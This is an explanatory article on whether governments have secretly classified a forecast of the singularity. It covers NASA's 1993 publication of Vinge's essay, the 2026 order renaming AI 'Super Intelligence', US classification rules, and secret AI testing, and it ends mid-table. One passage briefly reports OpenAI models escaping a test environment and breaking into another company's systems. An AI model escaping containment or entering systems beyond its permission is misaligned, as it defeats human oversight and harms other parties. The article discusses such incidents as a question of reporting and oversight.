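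Resembling a religion does not make a forecast false. Warnings of nuclear war also describe a sudden end to the world, and the weapons are real. A forecast that people want to believe because they fear death can still be true. Kurzweil replies in much the same way, pointing out that his predictions rest on data about computing. The comparison is more useful for understanding how people hold the belief. Someone who needs the singularity to come is likely to read every advance as a sign of it and, when a predicted date passes, to move the date instead of giving up the forecast. Asking in advance what would count against the forecast is the remedy for this.

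### How a forecast comes to sound certain

*Making AI Inevitable*, a 2025 paper by Fisher and Severini, focuses more on assumptions than on faith. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable, while weak ones treat it as likely. In his 1983 column, Vinge was already more certain of the outcome than of how it would happen, writing that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Fisher and Severini find the same confidence in Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", and in Suleyman, who distances himself from the movement but writes as if technology grew exponentially according to its own logic.

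Fisher and Severini's most interesting example is Bostrom, who rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. They suspect that the experts had absorbed those same arguments. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of the people invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend conferences on human-level AI are more likely than most to expect it. This is a serious flaw in the surveys, though it doesn't show why the respondents believed what they did. Live Science cites a larger analysis from 2025, covering more than 8,000 predictions, in which some forecasters gave roughly even odds of human-level AI within a few decades. The larger sample doesn't remove the bias if forecasters learn from one another.

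Sceptics have also fitted curves too confidently. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. The figure in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute depends on questions that science may never fully answer. That seems too strong. One of their questions is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up, which is close to asking whether the return to research effort is above 1. Economists can estimate that return, even if their present estimates are poor.

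The paper is more persuasive about the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini draw on Vinge's point about competition to argue that this belief drives the race. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. If AGI is possible, belief can determine how much money and effort people put into building it. If Fisher and Severini are right, governments and companies have more choice about the future than talk of inevitability suggests.

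## What have governments published about the singularity?

US government bodies have published writing about the singularity for decades, mostly the views of individuals. In 1993 NASA published Vinge's essay, which included a dated forecast, in the proceedings of a symposium it sponsored. In 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but it used the term for ordinary AI and did not predict a singularity.

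These publications differ in how far they represent an official position. An agency that publishes a guest's paper has agreed only that the paper is worth reading, and an officer's thesis gives the officer's own opinion. A report issued in a congressional committee's own name, or a signed presidential order, commits the institution much more firmly.

### How NASA came to print a dated forecast

NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, Ohio, advertised the symposium more than four months ahead. On 11 November, Herb Schilling, who worked there, posted *Announcement and CFP* (Schilling, 1992) to two computer graphics groups and one robotics group on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards older than the web. He listed Vinge among five featured speakers and described him as a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He warned that places were limited but set no other condition for attending.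 He also invited papers on ideas "that may be considered unconventional or visionary" and encouraged Cleveland students to join a lunar rover robot project.

The organisers mainly wanted to explore how cyberspace and virtual reality might help with space propulsion, power and communication, and the message didn't mention the singularity. A copy survives in a CD-ROM archive of Usenet posts, so NASA could not have withdrawn the announcement later.

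The symposium, called Vision-21, took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, near Cleveland. NASA's catalogue record lists the Lewis centre as the venue, but Schilling's message and the organisers' foreword name the hotel. According to the record, the symposium was meant to encourage thinking across disciplines about the science and technology people would need to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years".

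NASA published the proceedings that December as Conference Publication 10129. Vinge's essay opens the section of featured talks, on page 11, and a summary of a workshop discussion with him appears near the end of the volume. The front page has the mark "Unclas", short for unclassified, in a block of catalogue numbers. The mark shows that the volume wasn't secret when NASA catalogued it, but cataloguers routinely put it on ordinary reports, so it doesn't mean that anyone examined Vinge's forecast and judged it safe to release.

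Depository libraries then received NASA's volume on microfiche, under shipping list number 94-0449-M, according to one library's record. NASA didn't control these libraries, which get federal publications free and must let the public read them. The National Technical Information Service, the government's distributor of technical reports, also handled the volume, and a scan is now free on NASA's technical reports server. Once libraries held the microfiche, no agency could practically have made the essay secret.

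The claim that governments have classified a forecast of the singularity is therefore partly true. NASA did issue a document that predicts the singularity and gives a date for it, but the prediction was Vinge's, and NASA published it rather than classifying it.

### Why hosting a talk is different from agreeing with it

The organisers belonged to a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at the Lewis centre. One of them, Marc Millis, explained in the proceedings why the group worked informally. He wrote that organisations have to judge future projects on firm information, which exists only for fairly mature subjects, so their formal procedures "are not well suited to nurture fledgling ideas". The group gave people a place to discuss ideas that NASA couldn't yet judge.

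Millis also drew a diagram of the steps by which an idea becomes useful, from conjecture through science and technology to commerce. He labelled conjecture "a wishful VISION". By this scheme, Vinge's essay was an untested conjecture, the lowest step.

As an example of the group's methods, Millis included a worksheet from its smaller discussions at the centre. Listeners had to write down what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, then what was negative, before offering suggestions. They were warned against doubt and "looking for what's wrong". This is a sensible way to draw out new ideas, which people often dismiss too early, but it doesn't test forecasts well. A friendly hearing from such a group is therefore not a sign that NASA had examined Vinge's dates.

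Few readers would take the other papers in the volume as statements of NASA policy, and Vinge's essay has the same standing. One contributor proposed to organise the survey, exploration and eventual colonisation of the Milky Way. Another described "utility fog", which he called a universal physical substance. A third applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network, to the question of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

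The organisers themselves described computers in much more familiar terms. Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, who worked for a NASA contractor, called the computer "the outstanding new tool of our century" and compared it with the telescope. He warned that scientists and engineers who failed to embrace it would become obsolete. Vinge's essay, which begins a few pages later, is about machines that would make everyone obsolete, whether or not they had embraced computers.

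The organisers had some sympathy for the wider vision. The volume opens with a short poem, signed "GL 1993", in which robots explore the universe ahead of people. Millis wrote that nobody could yet trace a breakthrough to the group's work, but he claimed that it had improved communication between disciplines, provided mental stimulation and answered some lingering "what-if" questions.

The symposium's stated purpose suggests that NASA had not adopted Vinge's forecast of an early end to the human era, because an agency that believed it would have had little reason to ask what people would need for a thousand years in space. If NASA had adopted the forecast, its officials would have stated it in the agency's name or changed plans and budgets because of it.

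### From an officer's thesis to a congressional warning

Major Kyle Hopkins's 2022 staff-college thesis on superintelligence is public, but it is a student's own argument. Examiners judge the quality of the research, and reviewers check for anything they must withhold before release, but neither step makes the conclusion Army policy. The thesis is good evidence that an officer could study superintelligence openly, but much weaker evidence of what his commanders expected.

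The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued its report of 31 August 2026 in its own name, so the report has a higher standing. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reported the committee's warning that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

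The comparison came partly from Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who gave evidence to the committee. He recalled the 9/11 Commission's finding that the government had failed to take seriously a threat that didn't fit its existing categories, and failed to connect information scattered among its agencies. He thought AI presented a similar challenge twenty-five years later.

The dangers the newspaper describes all come from people. The committee warned that groups without state backing can now buy or download tools for an attack. It also said that America's adversaries were using AI for advanced cyber operations, for producing propaganda quickly, and for gathering information in minutes with little cost or training. Buchanan said the United States should keep leading in AI and do everything in its power to deny China the same capabilities. He was describing a contest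 between the two countries, whereas a machine that pursued its own goals would endanger both.

Even so, the report counts against the idea that officials suppress talk of an AI catastrophe, since a committee with access to secret intelligence publicly warned of consequences on the scale of 11 September. Its members may know more than they published. But a "failure of imagination" means that officials didn't see a danger coming, whereas the claim of a hidden takeover requires them to have seen it clearly and kept quiet.

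### The order that renamed AI

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his later explanation: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

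A week after the speech, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which appeared the same day as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the full text. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

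The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation after a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government might well put the word "superintelligence" on its websites to make AI sound impressive, but it would be unlikely to do so if it wanted to hide a coming superintelligence.

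For now, the order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean exactly what an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), summarises this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. The definition requires neither superhuman ability nor self-improvement, so a program that recommends films could qualify. The White House has already used the term for America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services and should later handle passport renewals.

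Neither a film recommender nor the leading AI systems of 2026 meet the older standard for superintelligence. Wiley points out that the order didn't change which technologies federal law covers. The order also didn't make any system more capable.

Trump's order justifies the new name by stating that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use, which it dates to seventy years earlier, in the 1950s. Today's systems can do many things that would have astonished the field's founders, but some people of that generation envisioned much more than exists now. In 1951 Turing talked about machines taking control, and in 1962 Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978.

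### The missing definition

The order also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days from 29 September, until 28 November, to propose legislative language defining "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, list any changes that other laws would need, and recommend further action by the President.

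No news report of a proposal seems to have appeared by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the President but doesn't require him to publish it. The proposal wouldn't change federal law by itself, since only Congress can amend a statute.

The wording of the task also makes it unlikely that Kratsios would adopt the older meaning. His definition has to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, which describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help people in science and medicine. This resembles what Vinge called intelligence amplification, at least in a mild form. The opening section does not mention machines that surpass all humans and then design their successors.

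The administration has tried to spread the term "super intelligence" beyond government without waiting for a new definition. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The SEC could issue guidance to companies or question them about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

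The renaming makes government records harder to interpret for anyone searching them. Before September 2026, "superintelligence" in an official paper usually had something like Bostrom's meaning. After that date, it may refer to a chatbot, a fraud detector or a tool for sorting job applications. A future federal document containing the words "Super Intelligence" could look like proof of a secret forecast when the agency is only following the house style. Readers would have to check the document's date and what system it describes.

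The Justice Department announced a "Super Intelligence Task Force" on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the internal memorandum that set it up. The task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, and guard against misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. In all of these cases, humans are using AI to break the law. The task force will also absorb the work of an "Artificial Intelligence Task Force" that the department had announced in January.

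### What the President says about takeover

In October, Trump said that many people expect AI to affect human development more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. In the growth estimates that Hanson studied, the move to industry was already an enormous jump, so a larger one would be as dramatic as many singularity forecasts. But Trump gave no date or growth rate, so his remark is too vague to check as a forecast.

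The same article describes warnings from AI executives and researchers that the technology could escape human control and endanger or destroy humanity. It reports, without quoting Trump directly, that he doesn't share these fears and maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI's development.

Someone could think AI was dangerous and still believe that slowing down was impossible. Kratsios made a related argument at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, saying that governments should avoid creating international bodies that might hold back innovation. He supported testing AI models and cooperating on cybersecurity, so he wasn't claiming that AI carries no risks.

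The President's dismissal shows only that his public position is the opposite of a takeover forecast. It is weak evidence of what officials believe in private, because officials who were hiding a forecast would deny it too. The administration also wants American companies to develop AI quickly. That is slightly stronger evidence that officials don't expect a takeover, since people who expected to lose control to machines would have a strong reason to slow down. But it isn't conclusive, because Vinge predicted that competition would push governments forward even if they were terrified.

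### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that he would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". As director, Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies and is the President's main intelligence adviser.

The group was announced publicly on social media, although its name and leader might suggest a secret unit preparing for superhuman machines. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump described its aims as keeping America ahead in "Super Intelligence" and protecting the interests of Americans. The group will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. Clayton, who isn't an AI researcher, spent more than two decades at a law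 firm, where he helped set up its cybersecurity practice, and ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. He took up his intelligence post only in August 2026. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," which fits Vinge's expectation of a race.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives more detail, though it draws partly on media reports about the group's charter and notes that the White House has released little information. The group includes the Vice President and the Defense Secretary. It will look at biological threats and at risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their systems' safeguards.

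That last item bears more directly on the question of control than anything in the order that renamed AI. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July also broke into another company's systems. The reported charter treats such incidents as a problem of security and oversight. A duty to report them would help officials find out how often they happen and give the government better evidence for or against a takeover than company announcements could.

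Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would bring real protections or be a public-relations exercise. Clayton expects the rules to develop through discussion with the industry, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. That comparison is limited because banks work under laws that regulators can enforce, while the companies' main commitments so far come from an accord that Trump called morally binding.

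On 3 December, the Force met the companies that had signed that accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced afterwards. The table adds the two deadlines Trump set for his officials.

| Date | What is due | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2026 | A proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence" | Kratsios |
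| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and an announced process for internal controls | The six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls, and a meeting of an independent board committee | The six companies |
| About 1 February 2027 | A report on AI's risks and opportunities | The Super Intelligence Force |

The last date is based on the assumption that the Force's 120 days began on 4 October. If they began when the charter took effect, the report may come later.

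The companies' controls are supposed to check the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether the models do what people intend. One stated purpose is to make sure the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The public agreement covers a small version of the takeover problem, in which a system does something unwanted and its makers have to notice and correct it. It doesn't imply that the government expects to fail at this on a larger scale.

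At the same meeting, officials repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography is the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. The assessment covers only one risk in the near future, so it is much easier to check than a forecast of the singularity. The White House published the conclusion without the analysis behind it.

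The Force will send its report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The announced arrangements don't commit them to publishing it, so they could release all of it, part of it or none.

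## Could a government classify such a prediction, and what about AI is secret?

The White House could choose never to publish the Super Intelligence Force's report, but that wouldn't make the report classified. Classification is a formal act, and its rules would sometimes allow a US agency to classify its own forecast of superintelligence, but not the forecasts that Vinge and Kurzweil published. The government keeps some of its AI work secret, mainly tests of AI models and intelligence tools. None of this work is known to contain a forecast of the singularity.

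### How information becomes classified

Executive Order 13526 governs most US secrets. President Barack Obama signed it on 29 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. A later president could replace it without asking Congress, but it was still in force in August 2026, when Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), cited it as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

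The order's text, which is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions for classifying new information. All of them have to be true:

1. The person who classifies the information has the authority to do so.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
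4. The official expects its release to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The President, the Vice President and the heads of agencies can classify information, and they can give this authority to other officials in writing. An analyst or contractor without it who writes something sensitive has to protect the material and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A government researcher without this authority therefore couldn't classify their own prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

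The listed subjects include military plans, intelligence methods, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. The one that fits AI best is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". This category is broad, but the order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

Officials label information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national defence or foreign relations, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs protection, they must leave it unclassified. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to save an agency from embarrassment.

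Officials don't always follow these limits. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant" and says "damage to the national security" is a vague phrase that Congress should define. So a rule against hiding embarrassing forecasts doesn't prove that nobody has hidden one.

Most classified documents are classified because they quote or summarise material that is already secret, and so take on its markings. Officials call this derivative classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original. A forecast of superintelligence that cited a classified report on a Chinese laboratory could easily become secret this way, even if nobody thought the forecast itself was dangerous.

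### How long the secret lasts

An official who classifies something must also set a date or event for declassifying it, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless an exemption applies. A forecast written in 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, would have been due for declassification at the end of 2018. One written in 2005, when Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, would be due at the end of 2030.

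Agencies can exempt information that would, for example, expose a human source, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, weaken American codes or reveal current weaknesses in important systems. Most exemptions end after 50 years. The main exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, although agencies can ask for others in extraordinary cases. Agencies need approval from a panel of senior officials to keep anything secret past 75 years. ISOO (2026) published an updated list of approved exemptions on 3 August.

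A date for the singularity doesn't obviously fit any of these exemptions, though the intelligence used to predict it might. A very old forecast is therefore less likely to still be secret. If an agency had written one in 1965, the year of Good's paper, even the 50-year limit would have passed at the end of 2015.

But a record can lose its classification and still be hard to get. The panel that hears appeals has more than 1,200 waiting, and ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their deadlines. Harper says the National Archives can't declassify other agencies' records and has to send them back for review, which can delay a release by decades. Records without permanent historical value can also stay classified until the agency destroys them, so the agency could lawfully destroy a forecast in a minor working file before anyone outside the government had read it.

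### Nuclear data and patents

Nuclear weapons information comes under a much stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It uses the term Restricted Data for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. People call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. On The Portal Wiki, the podcaster Eric Weinstein gives the example of a person with no government job who writes down an idea relevant to nuclear weapons at a café table. On this reading of the law, the page is secret as soon as the person writes it.

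The courts have never fully settled whether the government can enforce this against private citizens, who have a constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. A forecast of superintelligence would be Restricted Data only if it also contained nuclear information.

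The government can also impose secrecy on private inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it, and more than 5,000 are in force. An inventor who applied to patent a method for making AI improve itself could receive such an order. The Act doesn't cover forecasts, because they aren't inventions and can't be patented.

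Britain's system has a different legal basis. The government marks its papers OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET as a matter of policy, while the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and contractors to disclose certain kinds of information. In most cases, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging, however the document was marked. A British department could keep its own forecast of superintelligence secret, but like an American agency, it could not make a published book secret.

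### Applying the rules to a forecast

The table applies the American conditions to two kinds of forecast, assuming that an official with the right authority wants to classify both.

| Condition | Vinge's or Kurzweil's published forecast | An agency's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Is it government information? | No, private authors wrote it for the public | Yes, if staff or contractors produced it |
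| Is it on a listed subject? | Possibly, as a technological matter | Probably, if it concerns national security |
| Would release cause damage that an official can describe? | Hardly, since anyone can already read it | It depends on what the forecast reveals |
| Can the official classify it? | No | Yes, if there is describable damage |

NASA printed Vinge's essay, but that doesn't change the answer, because the agency released it to the public. If Kurzweil had written a forecast for the Army while he was advising it, that forecast would be information produced for the government, and an official could consider classifying it. Advising the Army doesn't make his books government information.

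The hard part of classifying an agency's own forecast is describing the damage its release would cause. Suppose an analyst uses intercepted messages to predict that a Chinese company will build a superintelligent system in 2029. Publishing the full report would show China which messages the United States can read, so an official would have a strong case for classifying it.

If the report contained only the sentence "superintelligence will probably arrive in 2029", the case for classifying it would be much weaker. Forecasters outside government regularly publish such dates, and alarming the public doesn't in itself harm defence or foreign relations. An official could still argue that the date would show rivals what the United States was planning for. The order also requires officials to mark which parts of a document are classified, so in principle they could release the date and keep its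 sources secret.

An agency could classify even a forecast that it built entirely from public papers. The order allows this for a compilation of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new and the result meets the usual conditions. A classified forecast of the singularity is therefore legally possible, but that isn't evidence that one exists.

### What is known to be secret

The best-known classified document on AI policy is the annex to a national security memorandum that President Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024. According to the public part of the memorandum, the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders can't rule out that it also contains a forecast. Ben Buchanan, the professor who later gave evidence to the House Intelligence Committee, was Biden's special adviser on AI. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*,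 a podcast interview from March 2025, he said that the memorandum included a long account of things the government would not do with AI.

Some of the secret work involves testing whether AI models know too much about weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. These tests have to be secret because the people running them need to know the correct answers, and a weapons designer could learn from the questions alone which facts matter. Some of the results led to public work. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

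A newer programme concerns hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models". Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any compulsory licence.

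In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so outside researchers won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

This programme could produce the data for a secret forecast. If officials test each new model in the same way, they will have a record of how fast hacking ability is improving, and they could extend that trend into the future as Kurzweil did with computer prices. But the forecast would cover only hacking, and predicting an intelligence explosion would also require evidence about AI research.

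Intelligence agencies also use AI to make predictions. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has released heavily censored papers about a programme called Sentient. A spokeswoman told The Verge in 2019 that it takes in large amounts of data, learns what is normal, picks out what is unusual and helps to forecast what adversaries might do. It can also help decide where to point satellites next. The public description doesn't suggest that Sentient is conscious, despite its name, or that it predicts the future of AI.

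Agencies also use commercial models for secret work. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, told Klein that the Defense Department and Anthropic agreed in the summer of 2024 on the use of Claude in classified settings. Such use had become common enough for ISOO (2026) to issue guidance on handling classified information with AI tools. Officials' questions to these systems are secret, but the systems are often closely related to products the public can use.

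In March 2025, Anthropic sent the government public recommendations for a national AI plan. It proposed classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats. In the same public document, Anthropic wrote that it expected AI systems that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to appear in late 2026 or early 2027.

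Buchanan's account of his time in the White House fits this pattern. He said AI companies rarely lobbied him for particular policies and mostly told him to prepare, because the technology was "coming much sooner than you think". The companies were giving officials much the same warning they gave the public. Officials may have added secret intelligence to it, but Buchanan's account gives no reason to think they had independently discovered when the technology would arrive.

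### Did officials threaten to classify mathematics?

In May 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met Biden administration officials in Washington to argue against strict regulation. Two months later, Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported Andreessen's account of what they heard. He said the officials told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had "vanished", and that they could do the same for AI. He quoted them as saying they would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen called the quotation verbatim and said he couldn't accept linear algebra becoming a state secret.

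He discussed the meetings again in December 2024 with the journalist Bari Weiss. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he found them "absolutely horrifying" and that they played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump.

Horowitz gave his own version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He said he had told an official that AI was mathematics, so restricting models meant outlawing some mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified.

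Both accounts include the comparison with nuclear physics, which makes it more likely that an official said something like it. The important difference is that in Andreessen's version, officials said what they would do if research went in a direction they disliked, while in Horowitz's, one official claimed only that the government had the power. Horowitz was speaking nearly two years after the meeting. The two men also aren't independent witnesses, since they run a firm that invests in AI start-ups, and both had endorsed Trump by the time Andreessen's account appeared in Fortune.

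No official who was present seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about mathematics. The replies have mostly addressed Andreessen's other claim, that the administration wanted two or three large companies to control AI. In the March 2025 interview, Buchanan listened to a recording of that claim and said he had met Andreessen once. He recalled Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition, and he pointed to the administration's record of supporting competition. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, who had attended meetings with the administration, denied ever hearing a plan to limit AI to a few companies.

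In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a clip of the Weiss interview, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. His endorsement adds little to Andreessen's claim, because Sacks hadn't worked in the Biden administration and wasn't giving evidence of his own.

If an official did say it, the official claimed more power than the current rules give. An agency could classify AI research that it paid for or controlled, if the work was clearly connected to national security. It couldn't classify linear algebra, which is in thousands of textbooks, or a private company's results that the government didn't own or control. To treat AI like nuclear weapons data, the government would need a new law from Congress, which would probably face a free-speech challenge.

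The closest precedent in mathematics is a minor case from 1978. At the NSA's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order within months. Academic research on encryption continued in public.

The history of physics also doesn't quite match the story. The United States did classify whole lines of research, including work on fusion power until 1958, but government scientists continued the research in secret. Horowitz himself pointed out that secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. He also wondered whether hidden discoveries might explain why fundamental physics has progressed so slowly since, but admitted he didn't know what was still classified.

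The administration's next actions are better evidence of its policy than one remark in a meeting. Around July 2024 it published a report on "open-weight" models, whose makers let anyone download the numbers that determine how the model works. Buchanan said the report found no evidence yet that would justify restricting them. An administration preparing to make the mathematics of AI secret would have had little reason to let companies keep giving away finished models. Even in Andreessen's version, the officials were talking about stopping research they considered dangerous, and he didn't report that they predicted a singularity or gave a date for one.

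## Is there any document behind the claim, and why do people believe it?

Nobody has produced a government document that predicts the singularity, and the claim that one exists has no known author. But people who believe the claim can point to secret work by several founders of the idea, an NSA programme named SKYNET, and some headlines that seem to state that officials know what is coming.

### What a search turns up

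A general web search found no original source for the claim, whether a leaker, an article or a document number. The search didn't cover the FBI's online reading room, the National Archives, agencies' logs of FOIA requests, or the National Security Archive, a private institute in Washington that collects declassified records. It also didn't fully cover fact-checking sites, which have dealt with similar rumours, such as the supposed CIA document about the end of the world. A document, or a forgotten first version of the story, could still turn up in any of these places.

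The released papers of the CIA and the NSA contain a few items that a believer could quote. The best is *Time Is*, in which Howard Campaigne repeated Good's remark about the last invention. According to NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*, Campaigne was the codebreaking agency's Chief of Research from 1957 to 1970, so he held that post when he discussed machines of unlimited ability in 1964.

The rest of his paper is less dramatic. Campaigne did not say when such a machine would be built or warn that it might take control. He thought nobody had yet shown a machine doing induction, which he described as jumping to conclusions. He called the idea that a machine would soon be chess champion "fatuous", on the grounds that cyclists aren't allowed in Olympic footraces either. His reason for building a thinking machine was "self-respect", which he also gave as the reason people climb Everest.

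Campaigne's bibliography, which Ptak (2011) transcribed, includes a May 1963 paper by Good on the economical construction of an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine". That paper is a simpler explanation for the idea they shared than a secret exchange between them. A believer might suspect such an exchange because an interview with Campaigne in the NSA's files mentions his short wartime tour at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre where Good worked, and the two men may have talked.

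The closest CIA document is Orrin Clotworthy's 1962 essay about computers. In his 2013 article *The CIA's eerily accurate technology predictions from 1962*, Kastrenakes wrote that one of the essay's ideas, a "stand-in brain" that would simulate a foreign leader, reminded him of Kurzweil's singularity. The stand-in brain is closer to copying a mind than to machines that design better machines. The article also described the papers as newly declassified, although the CIA had released the essay in full twenty years earlier. The agency had reprinted the essay in its journal in December 2012, which may be why it looked new.

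Clotworthy did make forecasts for the agency. He imagined that by about 1975 a computer might keep a "stability index" for every government in the world and update it as reports came in. He also expected intelligence officers to call the computer "the monster". He meant that staff would blame it for all their grievances, though the name sounds sinister out of context.

More papers of this kind may exist. The Black Vault's *NSA Technical Journals* has a 202-page index of articles the NSA published for its own staff between 1956 and 1980. One title from 1969 is "Key to The Extraterrestrial Messages". Someone who saw only the title might think the agency had received messages from aliens. If a similarly striking title about superhuman machines turned up, people would need to read the article before drawing conclusions.

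### What would count as evidence

Real secrets leave traces that other people can check, and each kind of trace has a genuine example.

| Evidence | What it needs | A genuine example |
|---|---|---|
| An official record | An agency, a date, markings and an archive reference | Campaigne's NSA interview, with its secrecy marking and release stamp |
| A FOIA release | A request and the agency's reply | The CIA's 68 pages on Soviet AI research |
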